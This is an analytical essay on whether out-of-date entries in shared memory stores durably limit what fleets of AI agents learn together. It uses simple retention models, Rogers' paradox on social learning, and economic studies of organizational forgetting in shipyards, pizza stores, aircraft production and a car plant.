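# Whether Decay of Shared Memory Durably Limits What Populations of AI Agents Can Learn Together

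## How a fleet of AI agents learns through a shared store

An AI agent is a model running with tools and instructions so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, fixing it and testing the fix. A fleet is many agents, often copies of the same model, working for one operator or toward one goal. Agents in a fleet can pool what they learn in a shared store, a body of text outside the model that many of them write to and read from. This shared memory decays, or becomes less useful, as its contents go out of date, contradict one another or lose accuracy in rewriting. People who build and study these stores disagree about whether decay puts a lasting limit on what a fleet can learn this way.

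Fleets have already grown large. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform, as of August. This count does not show how many of them read the same notes.

### Why each task starts from nothing

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to calculate the next piece of text from the text so far. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and practice tasks, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, producing an answer does not change the weights.

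A model's weights could be updated during use, but developers have practical reasons to avoid this. An update needs some signal of whether the output was right, which ordinary use seldom supplies, and it takes more computation than answering does. One set of weights serves many customers, so an update from one customer's session would change the answers everyone else gets and might expose that customer's private material to them. Training on a narrow batch of new cases also tends to damage abilities the model already had. Developers test a particular version before releasing it, and the results would soon no longer apply if the weights kept changing. An operator can still add a fleet's experience to the weights by training further on records of past tasks, which produces a new version of the model.

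Within a single task, an agent depends on its context, the text the model receives each time the surrounding software calls it. *Agents that remember* (2026), which introduced a memory service from the cloud-computing company Cloudflare, divides an agent into three components: the harness, ordinary software that repeatedly calls the model and runs its tools; the model, which takes in context and returns text; and the state, which includes the current context and anything outside it, such as files and databases. Context has a size limit. Some models now accept more than a million tokens (words or fragments of words), but their output still gets worse as the context fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Harnesses therefore shorten the context from time to time, and Cloudflare complains that most agents permanently discard whatever this removes.

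By default, each session in Anthropic's hosted agent service starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends, according to the company's developer guide *Using agent memory*. If a hundred copies of the same model run into the same obstacle on the same morning, each works around it separately, and none is better prepared the next day.

Giving each agent a private notebook solves only part of this problem. The agent that hit the obstacle does better next time, but the other ninety-nine do not. *Memory as Asset*, a 2026 paper on who should control agents' memories, describes most existing designs as isolated silos that tie memory to one agent. For a lesson to pass from one agent to another, both need access to the same text.

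### One lesson, from first failure to rewrite

Suppose a company runs a billing service, and nobody has written down how to deploy a new version. Someone must first run a script called migrate.sh, which changes the layout of the company's database to suit the new version, and then restart the service.

An agent is deploying version 12 of the billing service. It restarts the service, which crashes. The agent reads in the error log that a database column is missing, so it searches the company's code, finds migrate.sh, runs it and restarts the service again, this time successfully. Before finishing, it adds an entry to the shared store: "Billing service: run migrate.sh before restarting. Otherwise the new version crashes on a missing database column."

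Systems differ in what triggers this writing. GitHub gives the agents in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, a tool for saving entries and leaves them to call it when they discover something likely to matter for later tasks. In an example from *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026), an agent reviewing a change notices that three files must all carry the same version number, and saves the rule with the lines of code that support it and the reason for keeping it. Cloudflare's service also accepts entries that agents choose to save, but it does most of its work in bulk. When the harness is about to shorten a context, it sends the conversation to the service, which picks out what seems worth keeping and drops what it already holds.

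A week later a second agent, which never saw the crash, gets the job of deploying version 13. The entry can help only if it reaches this agent's context, and systems differ in how they get it there. GitHub's harness puts the project's most recent entries in the prompt when a session starts. Anthropic presents the store as a folder of files, with a short note on where to look, and the agent opens what it wants with its usual file tools. In Cloudflare's design, the agent asks a question in plain words and the service composes an answer from the stored material. In each case the entry influences the second agent as any other text in its context would, and the agent's weights are the same as those of the agent that restarted the service too early the week before.

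The second agent runs migrate.sh first, and the deployment succeeds on a later attempt. The first attempt failed because the script needs about four minutes and the agent restarted the service after two. The agent adds to the entry that one must wait for the script to finish, and the third agent inherits the improved version. GitHub instructs its agents to make such corrections. Before relying on an entry, an agent should check the code that the entry cites. If the code contradicts the entry, the agent should save a corrected one. If the entry holds up and proves useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date. Renewal matters because GitHub (2026) set entries to expire after 28 days when it announced the feature in January. Anthropic's stores keep every past version of an entry, so an operator can trace who changed it and restore an earlier version.

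A fleet learns through a shared store as its agents write entries, retrieve them, act on them and rewrite them. The gain comes from the number of agents that go through this cycle after the first. For example, if one agent discovers a problem by crashing and records it, fifty later deployments can avoid the same crash.

Three months later, the company's engineers rebuild the deployment system so that it alters the database automatically at every release. They leave migrate.sh in the code because removing it is nobody's job. The entry is now stale, meaning it was true when an agent wrote it but no longer is. The next agent to follow it runs the script, and then the new system makes the same alteration again, locking the billing tables for four minutes while customers are trying to pay. The entry's text hasn't changed since the rebuild. If anything, it looks more reliable than it did at first,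 because many agents have used it successfully and improved its wording.

Ordinary events can make stored information wrong even if it was correct when it was saved. *Agent memory*, a survey of the field from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, lists reorganized code, replaced policies, reversed decisions and people changing roles among the causes. Another example, from GitHub, is a convention that an agent sees in one branch of a project (a parallel working copy where developers try out changes) but that the developers later alter or never adopt in the main version. Entries can also be wrong from the start or contradict one another.

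### What the stores of 2026 hold

A shared store could hold a lesson about deployment in several forms, and the form affects who writes it, when an agent sees it and how much weight the agent gives it.

The simplest shared store is a list of facts. GitHub Copilot stores facts about a project, each with citations to the code, and keeps individual users' preferences separately. GitHub lists its cloud agent, code reviewer and command-line tool as the products that use this memory. So if the reviewer learns a rule about log files, another agent can apply it when writing code later. Copilot's memory has been on by default for individual paying subscribers since March 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Cloudflare sorts the information it extracts into facts, events, instructions and tasks, and stores it in a named profile that a team of engineers and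 their agents can share.

Instruction files are an older and simpler way to share knowledge. In text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, people write down a project's commands, conventions and layout, and every colleague receives the file along with the code. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends adding to the file whenever the agent makes the same mistake twice, and keeping it under 200 lines, because a longer file takes up context and the agent follows it less closely. Claude Code also writes its own notes on the user's working preferences, corrections, ongoing projects and where to find outside information. These notes stay on one machine, so they serve one developer's sessions and not a fleet. The deployment example illustrates AAIF's distinction between rules that a project's maintainers have approved and conclusions that one agent has inferred. If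 a store mixes the two, agents can mistake an inference for an approved rule.

Lessons, such as the entry about migrate.sh, record what went wrong and what to do about it. Skills package a whole procedure, sometimes with scripts attached, and an agent loads one only when a task needs it. Anthropic advises moving any multi-step procedure out of the instruction file and into a skill, so a careful team would probably replace the two-line note with a deployment skill. A store can also keep the unedited log of what an agent did and saw, instead of distilling it into lessons or skills. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) formalizes this approach. A population of *n* agents, A = {A₁, …, Aₙ}, works across a set of environments. Each attempt at a task leaves a trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's moves and the environment's responses, and the shared memory D is the growing collection of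 all trajectories. Agents that add to D are producers and agents that search it for help are consumers, and one agent may be both. Different models can take part because they exchange only text.

Research systems often combine several forms. In *CORAL* (2026), a design for groups of agents that work on open-ended problems, the store is a directory of files that appears in every agent's workspace. One folder records each attempt with its score and the agent responsible. Another holds notes by topic, including a section for consolidated knowledge with a running file of gaps and contradictions, and a third holds skills. Each attempt has its own file so that agents working at the same time do not overwrite one another, and no file conflicts occurred in practice. Notes can still give opposite advice, which is presumably why the design includes a place to record contradictions.

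### What pooling has gained so far

The best measurements from daily use come from GitHub, which ran A/B tests of Copilot's agents with and without the store on real developers' work. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with the store and 83% without it. For the code reviewer, the share of comments that drew positive feedback rose from 75% to 77% with the store. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain, but they are modest, and GitHub sells the product it tested. If entries lapse after 28 days unless an agent renews them, the tests also did not measure the effect of an old store.

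Customers of Anthropic's service claim much more. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product announcement, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors at the Japanese company Rakuten but does not explain how Rakuten counted them. The lessons might have been just as useful to an agent in a private store. The research paper *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing, because it compares pooled experience with what each user's own agent had stored. Pooling helped, most of all when the user's own store held nothing relevant. Making the pool larger did not reliably improve results.

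Agents can also share findings while they work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for about $18,000 in computing, they closed 97% of the task's performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. With no comparison group of nine agents working without the forum, it is hard to say how much of the agents' result came from sharing findings and how much from 800 hours of work.

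### Two views of where this leads

On one view, decay durably limits what fleets can learn, as lost and outdated knowledge limits human organizations. The world keeps changing after an agent saves an entry, so every entry needs upkeep for as long as anyone relies on it, and the work grows with the store. A busier fleet writes more entries and also alters more of the systems they describe. Better search does not help, because it finds stale entries as readily as current ones. Deciding which entries still hold takes judgment, and the models that would have to judge are the ones whose errors got into the store. Supporters of this view can point to operators who already have this problem. Wright (2026), in *Shared Memory Quality*, describes a pool that all of a small operator's agents read as authoritative, with no way to flag an entry as stale or disputed, and expects a problem that seems fine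 with five users to become critical with fifty. Supporters can also cite AAIF, which doubts that agent memory is already solved, since difficulties appear when working parts have to stay correct over time and across many agents. They conclude that a fleet will learn quickly at first and then spend more and more of its effort maintaining what it already knows.

On the other view, decay is an engineering problem that a coordinated population of agents is unusually well placed to solve. Its holders accept that neglected stores deteriorate. Anthropic's *Dreams* notes that agents' piecemeal writing leaves duplicates, contradictions and stale entries, and describes a job in which a model reads a store alongside up to 100 past sessions and produces a cleaned copy, leaving the original untouched. An agent with this kind of duty is a curation agent. Because it reads many sessions, it can also spot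 recurring mistakes and shared ways of working that, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a single agent cannot see. Agents can also test entries when they use them. When GitHub deliberately planted false entries in its store, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and saved corrections. Human organizations forget largely because people leave, run out of time and dislike maintaining documents, and holders of this view see no reason for a fleet to have the same problems. An agent can read the whole deployment configuration before every release without getting bored, and each new generation of models should do such checking better and at lower cost. Any remaining decay is then a running expense to weigh against what the store saves.

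## What it would mean for decay to limit learning durably

The two sides could agree on what happened to the migrate.sh entry, and on how often such things happen, and still disagree about whether decay limits a fleet, because "limit" has several meanings. It can mean a ceiling on the fleet's useful knowledge, however long the fleet runs. It can mean that knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly than it would if nothing went stale. It can mean that the fleet can keep any amount of knowledge, but only if it keeps spending part of its time on upkeep. Or it can mean a defect in the stores built by 2026, which will go away as people build better ones.

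Each meaning of a durable limit needs its own evidence. Agents in Wright's pool had no way to flag stale entries, a defect that adding flags would partly fix. Anthropic's cleaning job shows that maintaining shared memory takes work. Neither fact settles whether a well-maintained store would stop growing.

A limit is durable if it persists despite both serious maintenance and better models. Serious maintenance means that the operator keeps checking, correcting and deleting entries until another hour of this work would save less than an hour of other work. Better models are later ones that check more accurately, cost less per check and learn faster from what they read. A store that nobody cleans will give poor results, but that doesn't show that the limit is durable, and neither do poor results from a store that today's models clean badly.

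Better models can also speed up the decay of shared memory. They may more often rebuild the systems that the entries describe. Some lessons serve only to help an old model work around its own weaknesses, and these become worthless when a new model replaces it.

### A stock that leaks

The simplest way to think about a ceiling is to treat useful knowledge as a stock with an inflow and a leak. Let K(t) be the number of useful entries in month t, r the retention rate (the share of them still useful a month later) and g the number of useful entries that agents add each month. Then

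K(t+1) = rK(t) + g.

If r = 0.9 and g = 100, values chosen for illustration, an empty store holds 100 useful entries after one month, 190 after two and 271 after three. Additions stay the same while losses grow with the stock, so the store levels off at 1,000 entries, where it gains and loses 100 a month. In general, the level is g/(1 − r). A store that starts above its level shrinks toward it. If a company gives the fleet 5,000 good entries on the first day, about 2,100 useful ones are left after a year.

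This is a real ceiling, but the operator can raise it. Doubling the additions would double it to 2,000, as would increasing retention from 0.9 to 0.95. Retention of 0.99 would bring it to 10,000. Economists have estimated the rate at which human firms retain know-how, but the rate for a fleet's store could be very different.

Using a single retention rate can also underestimate the ceiling, because knowledge goes stale at different speeds. Suppose that 80 of the 100 monthly entries concern things that change often, such as deployment steps, with retention of 0.8, and that the other 20 concern things that hardly change, with retention of 0.99. The fast-changing part levels off at 400 entries and the slow-changing part at 2,000, for a total of 2,400. Someone who measured the average retention of a month's new entries would get about 0.84 and predict a ceiling of only around 620. The error would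 take a long time to discover, since the slow-changing part needs almost six years to get halfway to its ceiling.

### Forgetting and the learning curve

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives the same kind of ceiling from a model of learning in animals, factories and neural networks. A learner meets situations one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed set, and for each one it either knows what to do or doesn't. Its learning level, L, is the probability that the next situation is one it has mastered and not forgotten. In the version with constant rates, the learner masters an unmastered situation with probability w when it comes up, and forgets a mastered one with probability u. The learning level then rises toward w/(w + u). If w is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the learner knows what to do at most 90% of the time, however long it learns.

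If all situations are equally likely, each with probability p, this is the stock equation with the level L in place of K, an inflow of pw, and a retention rate of 1 − p(w + u). Novikov concludes that the limit comes from a balance between mastering and forgetting, and isn't a property of the learner as such. The limit is therefore as durable as those two rates. A fleet that halves its forgetting rate, for example, raises its limit from 90% to about 95%.

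In this model, the learner forgets while outside conditions stay the same, whereas in a shared store the text survives but the world changes. The same arithmetic applies to both, except that in Novikov's version a situation can be forgotten only when it comes up, which is why p drops out of the final level. Entries in a store go stale whether or not anyone is looking at them. If we change the model so that forgetting can happen at every step, the level for each situation becomes pw/(pw + u), which depends heavily on p, how often the situation comes up. With w = 0.9 and u = 0.01, a situation that comes up one step in ten settles at 90%, and one that comes up one step in a thousand settles at 8%.

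In this variant, decay removes rare lessons first. This is bad for a fleet because agents are most likely to lack their own experience with rare problems, so pooled experience ought to help most there. GitHub's 28-day expiry has a similar effect by design, because agents don't renew entries they didn't need during that time.

Novikov also defines a group's experience in two ways: the probability that at least one member has mastered the next situation, and the probability that every member has. If ten agents with private notes each know a given lesson with probability one half, independently of one another, at least one of them knows it 99.9% of the time and all ten know it 0.1% of the time. A working shared store closes this gap by raising the probability that all ten know the lesson to 99.9%. However, the agents' errors are not independent when the world changes. For example, rebuilding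 a deployment system makes all ten agents' notes about it wrong on the same day.

A flattening learning curve is poor evidence of decay. Novikov shows that learning slows even without forgetting if some situations are much rarer than others, because what remains to be learned turns up less and less often. When the probabilities of the situations fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the share of cases not yet mastered falls in inverse proportion to the square root of experience, so halving it takes four times as many cases. To know whether decay is slowing a fleet's progress, one would have to measure forgetting directly.

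The model leaves out generalization, as Novikov acknowledges. In the model, a learner who has mastered ten situations gets no help with the eleventh. It therefore can't represent an agent that reads ten entries about failed deployments and works out the rule behind them. That kind of inference is much of what people hope to get from pooling.

### When knowledge produces more knowledge

The assumption of constant inflow is doubtful for a fleet whose agents build on what they read. If additions are instead proportional to the stock, so that g = aK, the equation becomes K(t+1) = (r + a)K(t). The stock then grows without limit if a is larger than 1 − r and shrinks toward zero if a is smaller.

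With r = 0.9 and a = 0.15, the stock grows 5% a month, compared with 15% without decay. Starting from 1,000 entries, the fleet has about 1,800 after a year instead of 5,350, and about 5,800 after three years instead of 153,000. Decay doesn't cap the stock here, but the fleet loses most of the entries it would otherwise have had. With a = 0.08, the same decay rate shrinks the stock by 2% a month toward zero.

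The disagreement is partly about how the shared store grows. If agents add to it at a steady rate, as staff add to a company handbook, decay puts a ceiling on what it can hold. If existing knowledge speeds up further discovery, as when a research fleet's current methods make its next experiments quicker, decay slows growth without capping it. In that case, raising retention from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the growth rate from 5% to 10%.

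Compounding requires entries that help agents discover further things worth writing down, which is more demanding than helping them finish a task. The migrate.sh lesson prevented some crashes and perhaps freed a little time, but it seems unlikely to lead to many new lessons. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* found that enlarging the pool didn't reliably improve results. That study measured help with users' tasks, not the rate of discovery, but its result still casts some doubt on a constant a.

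In an intermediate case, where additions grow with the square root of the stock, say g = 10√K, the stock again has a ceiling. Halving the loss rate, 1 − r, by raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 quadruples that ceiling from 10,000 to 40,000 entries.

A finite subject also brings the ceiling back. In one version of Novikov's model, the learner masters new situations faster the more it already knows, with gains per period of μL(1 − L). Learning starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens as it approaches complete mastery. If we add a loss of a tenth of L per period, which this version doesn't have, and set μ at 0.15, early growth is 5% a period, just as in the compounding case, but the curve flattens out at one third of complete mastery. This may be closer to the truth than endless growth for a fleet that runs one company's billing system, since there is a limited number of things to know about it, whereas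 a fleet that keeps moving into new subjects keeps adding to what it can learn.

### How large a store can the fleet keep up?

None of this yet includes maintenance. For illustration, a fleet of 1,000 agents working around the clock has 24,000 agent-hours a day. If the agents spend 10% of that time, or 2,400 agent-hours, checking entries, and each check takes 0.1 hours (six minutes), they can do 24,000 checks a day. If every entry needs a check every 30 days, the fleet can sustain 720,000 entries.

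Doubling the fleet doubles the number of entries it can sustain. If the world changes faster, so that entries need checks every 3 days, the same effort sustains only 72,000. The interval between checks depends on how fast entries go stale and how many bad ones the operator will tolerate. With retention of 0.9 a month and a check every 30 days, about 5% of the store is stale on an average day. If a store needs checks every 3 days to stay at 5%, a tenth of its entries go stale in that time, and only about a third would last a month.

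This looks like added labour rather than a ceiling on learning, since the operator can always assign more agents. Whether the labour is worthwhile depends on the entry. Checking an entry every 30 days takes about 1.2 agent-hours a year. If fifty deployments a year use the billing entry and each avoids a crash that would take ten minutes to sort out, the entry saves a little over eight hours, far more than the checks take. If it needs checking every 3 days, the checks take twelve hours and the entry isn't worth keeping. So even a perfectly managed store holds fewer entries in a fast-changing world, because fewer of them save more time than they take to check.

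Checking entries is also easier than repairing them. Deleting a stale entry stops it from misleading anyone, but it doesn't restore the useful knowledge, so r doesn't improve. To restore that knowledge, an agent has to find out what is true now. If 10% of 720,000 entries go stale each month, the fleet has to make 2,400 repairs a day. At an hour per repair, repairing takes as much time as checking, and upkeep rises from 10% to 20% of the fleet's time.

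Decay limits learning durably only if doubling the fleet does not double the store it can sustain. If a fleet of twice the size also rewrites its systems twice as often, the interval falls from 30 days to 15 and the sustainable stock stays at 720,000 entries, however many agents the operator adds. If the changes come mostly from outside, from customers, suppliers or the law, doubling the fleet does double the store. I expect most fleets to fall between these extremes. Faster checking helps regardless. At 36 seconds per check instead of six minutes, the original fleet could sustain 7.2 million entries. An operator can also have agents check entries only when they use them, as GitHub does, so that the amount of checking depends on the number of uses instead of the size of the store.

 

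### Copying in a changing world

A harder question is whether a shared store is better than none. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) gave a surprising answer to the equivalent question about animals. Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, living in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps go through the effort and danger of finding out for themselves which behaviour suits current conditions. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which is easier and safer.

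The copied behaviour may be old. Let p be the share of the population that copies, and e the chance in each generation that something disturbs the environment. The behaviour that a copier picks up began with an experimenter some number of generations back, and each further generation of age means one more copier in the chain and one more chance that the world has changed since. Adding up all the possible ages gives a copier an expected benefit of

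b(1 − p)(1 − e) / (1 − p(1 − e)),

where b is the value of behaving correctly, if copying itself costs nothing. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has just tested the environment, and copying beats experimenting. When everyone copies, nobody is watching the environment and the benefit is zero. Natural selection therefore increases the share of copiers until copying pays no better than experimenting. At that point the average success of the whole population is the same as if nobody had ever copied. Biologists call this result Rogers' paradox.

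*Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model in code, uses convenient numbers. Every individual starts with a success of 1 and gains 1 for behaving correctly. Experimenting lowers success by 0.2 and works half the time. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability 0.9, and a change makes every old behaviour wrong. The long-run averages for five kinds of population are as follows.

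| Population | Share behaving correctly | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone experiments | 50% | 1.30 |
| 83% copy (where selection settles) | 33% | 1.30 |
| 55% copy (the best fixed mix) | 45% | 1.36 |
| Everyone copies | 0% | 1.00 |
| Everyone copies, then experiments if the copy is wrong | 91% | 1.87 |

Once selection settles, fewer individuals behave correctly than in a population with no copying, and only the effort saved by copying makes up for it. But the operator of a fleet can keep the share of copiers from drifting to that point. Holding it at 55% gives a small gain, so the paradox in its original form applies to populations that nobody coordinates. It is still a reason to avoid a fleet in which every agent reads and trusts the store and never checks the systems it describes.

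Rogers listed three things the model left out. Its individuals don't prefer to copy successful individuals, don't choose how to learn based on the quality of the available information, and never improve what they have copied, so the value of copied information "does not accumulate; it decays". Agents with a shared store can do all three.

### Copying, then checking

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, replied to Rogers by modelling a critical learner, which copies first and experiments only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. It always does better than a pure copier and typically better than a pure experimenter. Once everyone learns this way, no rival strategy can spread unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying reduces fitness much more than experimenting does.

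The last row of the table shows why critical learning works. A critical learner experiments only when the copy is wrong, about 18% of the time with these numbers. The next generation can then copy each success, so critical learners do better as they become more common, whereas pure copiers do worse.

The strategy depends on recognizing wrong copies, and the table assumes that learners always can, without penalty. Subtracting 0.1 for every check lowers the average only from 1.87 to 1.77, but missed errors do more damage. If the check catches half of the wrong copies, the share behaving correctly falls from 91% to 77%. If it catches fewer than about 18% of them, individuals are right less often than if they had never copied anything. For a fleet, the argument therefore depends on the rate at which agents notice decay rather than the rate of decay itself.

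*When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that the paradox persists in populations with a realistic mix of ages. It also cites the general condition that culture raises average success only if it makes individual learning more accurate or easier. An entry that states a rule can do that by citing the lines of code behind it, so the next agent knows where to look and doesn't have to either trust the rule or start again.

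Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, asked what happens when solutions can improve without end, as a rock becomes a sharpened rock and then an axe with a handle. Each refinement makes a learner more successful but also makes the solution harder to copy in full. The paradox returned for pure copiers. Critical learners escaped it only when they set a high standard for "good enough", because with a low standard they copied an acceptable solution and few went on to find a better one.

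The best standard also depended on whether success was measured for the individual or the group. In one worked case, an individual did best by accepting any solution with three levels of refinement, while the group did best when everyone required six. An individual who keeps refining does the extra work, but those who later copy the result get much of the benefit. Likewise, an agent scored on its own task has little reason to improve an entry that already works well enough. The operator can change the scoring or assign some agents only to improve entries.

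Ehn and Laland also tried a learner that copies a solution and then always tries to improve it. Populations of these refiners accumulated far more over the generations than any others, but they still depend on accurate copying. If each level of refinement has a 0.95 probability of being copied correctly, a solution with twenty levels is copied intact about 36% of the time. At 0.99, it is copied intact about 82% of the time. Agents can copy files perfectly, which removes this cause of loss unless a model rewrites the text along the way or an agent skips a step when reading a long procedure.

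Who copies whom also affects how well a population does. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where offspring settled next to their parents and copiers learned from their neighbours. Pure copying could then spread even while it pushed average success below that of a population of experimenters. Critical learners usually solved this problem too, but under some conditions pure copiers still beat them. A fleet split into teams that read only their own stores has something like this structure, so a bad habit could spread within a team even though the fleet would be better off without it.

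## Forgetting in human organizations

Most attempts to measure a retention rate come from factories, shipyards and shops, and they grew out of research on what economists call learning by doing, in which producers become more efficient with experience. Scores of studies have found this effect. By the 1930s, writers on aircraft production had noticed that airframes took less labour as a factory built more of them. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

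The usual formula for the learning curve is

labour per unit = A × E^(−b),

where E is the organization's experience, A is the labour that the first unit takes, and b sets how fast labour falls. If b is 0.32, every doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by a fifth. Early studies measured experience by cumulative output, the number of units built so far. That choice rules out forgetting from the start, because a ship from three years ago adds as much to E as one from last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers let experience leak as in the stock equation, with each month's output as the inflow. They then search for the retention rate r that best fits the records of labour and output. A result of 1 means that nothing leaked.

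Changes in the rate of production reveal forgetting. Suppose a shipyard builds 10 ships a month for ten months and then 2 a month for the next six. If it forgets nothing, its experience rises from 100 ships to 112, and labour per ship falls by another 4%. If it keeps only 75% of its experience each month (r = 0.75), its experience falls from about 38 ships' worth to 13, and labour per ship rises by 40%.

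In these studies, researchers inferred forgetting from higher labour or cost than past output would predict, especially after a slowdown. They did not test what anyone remembered. Anything else that raises costs at such times will look like forgetting unless researchers measure it separately, and most of the later dispute is about this problem.

### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. The yards started at different dates and worked at different speeds, which provides the variation needed to estimate how long learning lasts. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted learning curves to the yards' monthly records and found that cumulative output greatly overstated the persistence of learning. In the best fit, yards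 retained about 75% of their experience each month, so a yard that stopped building would have had about 3% left after a year.

Yards that started later were more productive at the outset than the early ones had been, so some knowledge carried over between yards. Once a yard was running, though, it didn't seem to gain from what the others went on to learn.

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, applied the same method to 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores were franchises of one corporation but had ten owners. Over a year and a half of weekly data, the cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the stores quickly lost what they had learned. The estimated retention rate was about 0.83 a week, or 0.45 a month. Learning passed only between stores with the same owner, even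 though all of them sold the same product under the same name.

For aircraft, the main evidence is Benkard's 2000 paper *Learning and Forgetting: The Dynamics of Aircraft Production*. Benkard had labour records for almost every L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built from around 1970 to the early 1980s. Labour per aircraft fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, which a curve based on cumulative output cannot explain. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed retained about 61% of its experience from one year to the next, or 96% from one month to the next. Experience with one version of the plane was only partly useful for building another.

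The table makes the three estimates comparable. The last column shows where experience levels off if an organization produces at a steady pace.

| Case | Retained after a month | Retained after a year | Experience levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | 75% | 3% | 4 months' output |
| Pizza stores | 45% | under 0.01% | 6 weeks' output |
| L-1011 aircraft | 96% | 61% | 25 months' output |

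These rates are less damaging than they sound because the learning curve flattens. With b at 0.32, a yard that loses a quarter of its experience needs only about 10% more labour per ship. By the hundredth ship, the yard was mostly making small refinements to what it had learned from the first ten. A long stoppage does much more harm. After an idle year, labour per unit would triple at the shipyard's retention rate and rise by about 17% at the aircraft maker's.

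### Forgetting, or a shortage of parts?

The shipyard estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built new data on the yards from original documents in the National Archives. His estimates of forgetting are much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". One difference is that the new data let him control for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard moves to an unfamiliar type of ship, labour per ship goes up even if no one has forgotten how to build the old type.

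How much the yards learned is also uncertain. Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), showed that the estimated rate of learning changes after accounting for the yards' investment in new equipment. Some of the gain also came from lower quality. A yard that gets faster by buying better cranes or making worse welds has less experience to lose than the learning curve suggests.

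The aircraft estimate has also drawn a challenge from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), who argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations fit production records at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists on the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed.

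The research started with strikes at two companies, where costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to their usual level. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that managers and supervisors took over the work on the line during a strike, so the company kept practising even though the workers did not. The workers also came back afterwards, whereas a company that cuts production for years lays people off, and many never return. The strike results are therefore weak evidence against forgetting in general.

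Their second piece of evidence is stronger. They modelled costs using parts shortages, strikes and the number of in-service aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take spare parts from planes still on the production line. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including a period when costs rose as the factory sped up to meet new orders. Forgetting would also raise costs at that point, just after a slack period, so a study that leaves out parts shortages can easily mistake their effect for forgetting. When they applied the model to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller part than Benkard had found. However, they had to use a stand-in for Lockheed's parts shortages because the company's own figures weren't available.

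Together, the two challenges make it likely that shipyards and aircraft makers lost at most a few percent of their experience a month, and 25% a month now looks far too high. Neither challenge proves that organizations forget nothing. The pizza estimate rests on the same kind of inference. Anything that raised a store's costs for a few weeks, such as a new manager or fewer customers, could have lowered the estimate of how much experience the store retained.

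Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their workers to separate two ways that organizations lose skill. Paramedics take skill with them when they leave, and those who stay get worse at procedures they rarely perform. Both effects were sizeable, but the effect of turnover was about twice as large. Ambulance companies probably have an unusually hard time retaining skill, because so much of the work depends on one person's hands and judgment.

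### Knowledge that stays when people change

Levitt and colleagues studied records of nearly 200,000 cars that one plant built in a single model year, with several hundred assembly operations logged for each car. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and reorganized the workers into teams, so the plant was almost starting afresh. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, and eight weeks later that average had fallen by more than 80%.

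Seven weeks after the first shift began, the company added a second, with new workers who had spent one week watching at their stations. Virtually from the start, they made fewer defects per car than the first shift was making at the time. If the learning had been in the first shift's memories, the newcomers should have started somewhere near 70 defects per car and worked their way down. Days with many absences had somewhat more defects, but even large swings in absence changed the average number of defects only modestly.

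Levitt and colleagues conclude that the learning had become part of the plant, in its equipment and the way it organized the work. The setting makes this plausible. Software tracked each car and each tool, down to how hard a wrench had tightened a bolt, and alerted workers to defects. Team leaders trained their colleagues and gathered information from them. Someone who found a fault at a station could therefore get it fixed for whoever worked there next, without explaining it to each of them.

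Defects at the plant persisted in the same way. A fifth of the stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and stations with high defect rates stayed that way on both shifts. A problem on one car also raised the defect rate for the next 15 cars on the line, and although workers had gained experience, this effect was no weaker at the end of the year than at the beginning.

The company added a second variant of the car 17 weeks into production and a third 13 weeks after that. Each variant started with far more defects than the cars already in production, and each also caused more errors on those cars. Quality therefore fell when the work changed, even though the plant could replace half its workforce with little disruption.

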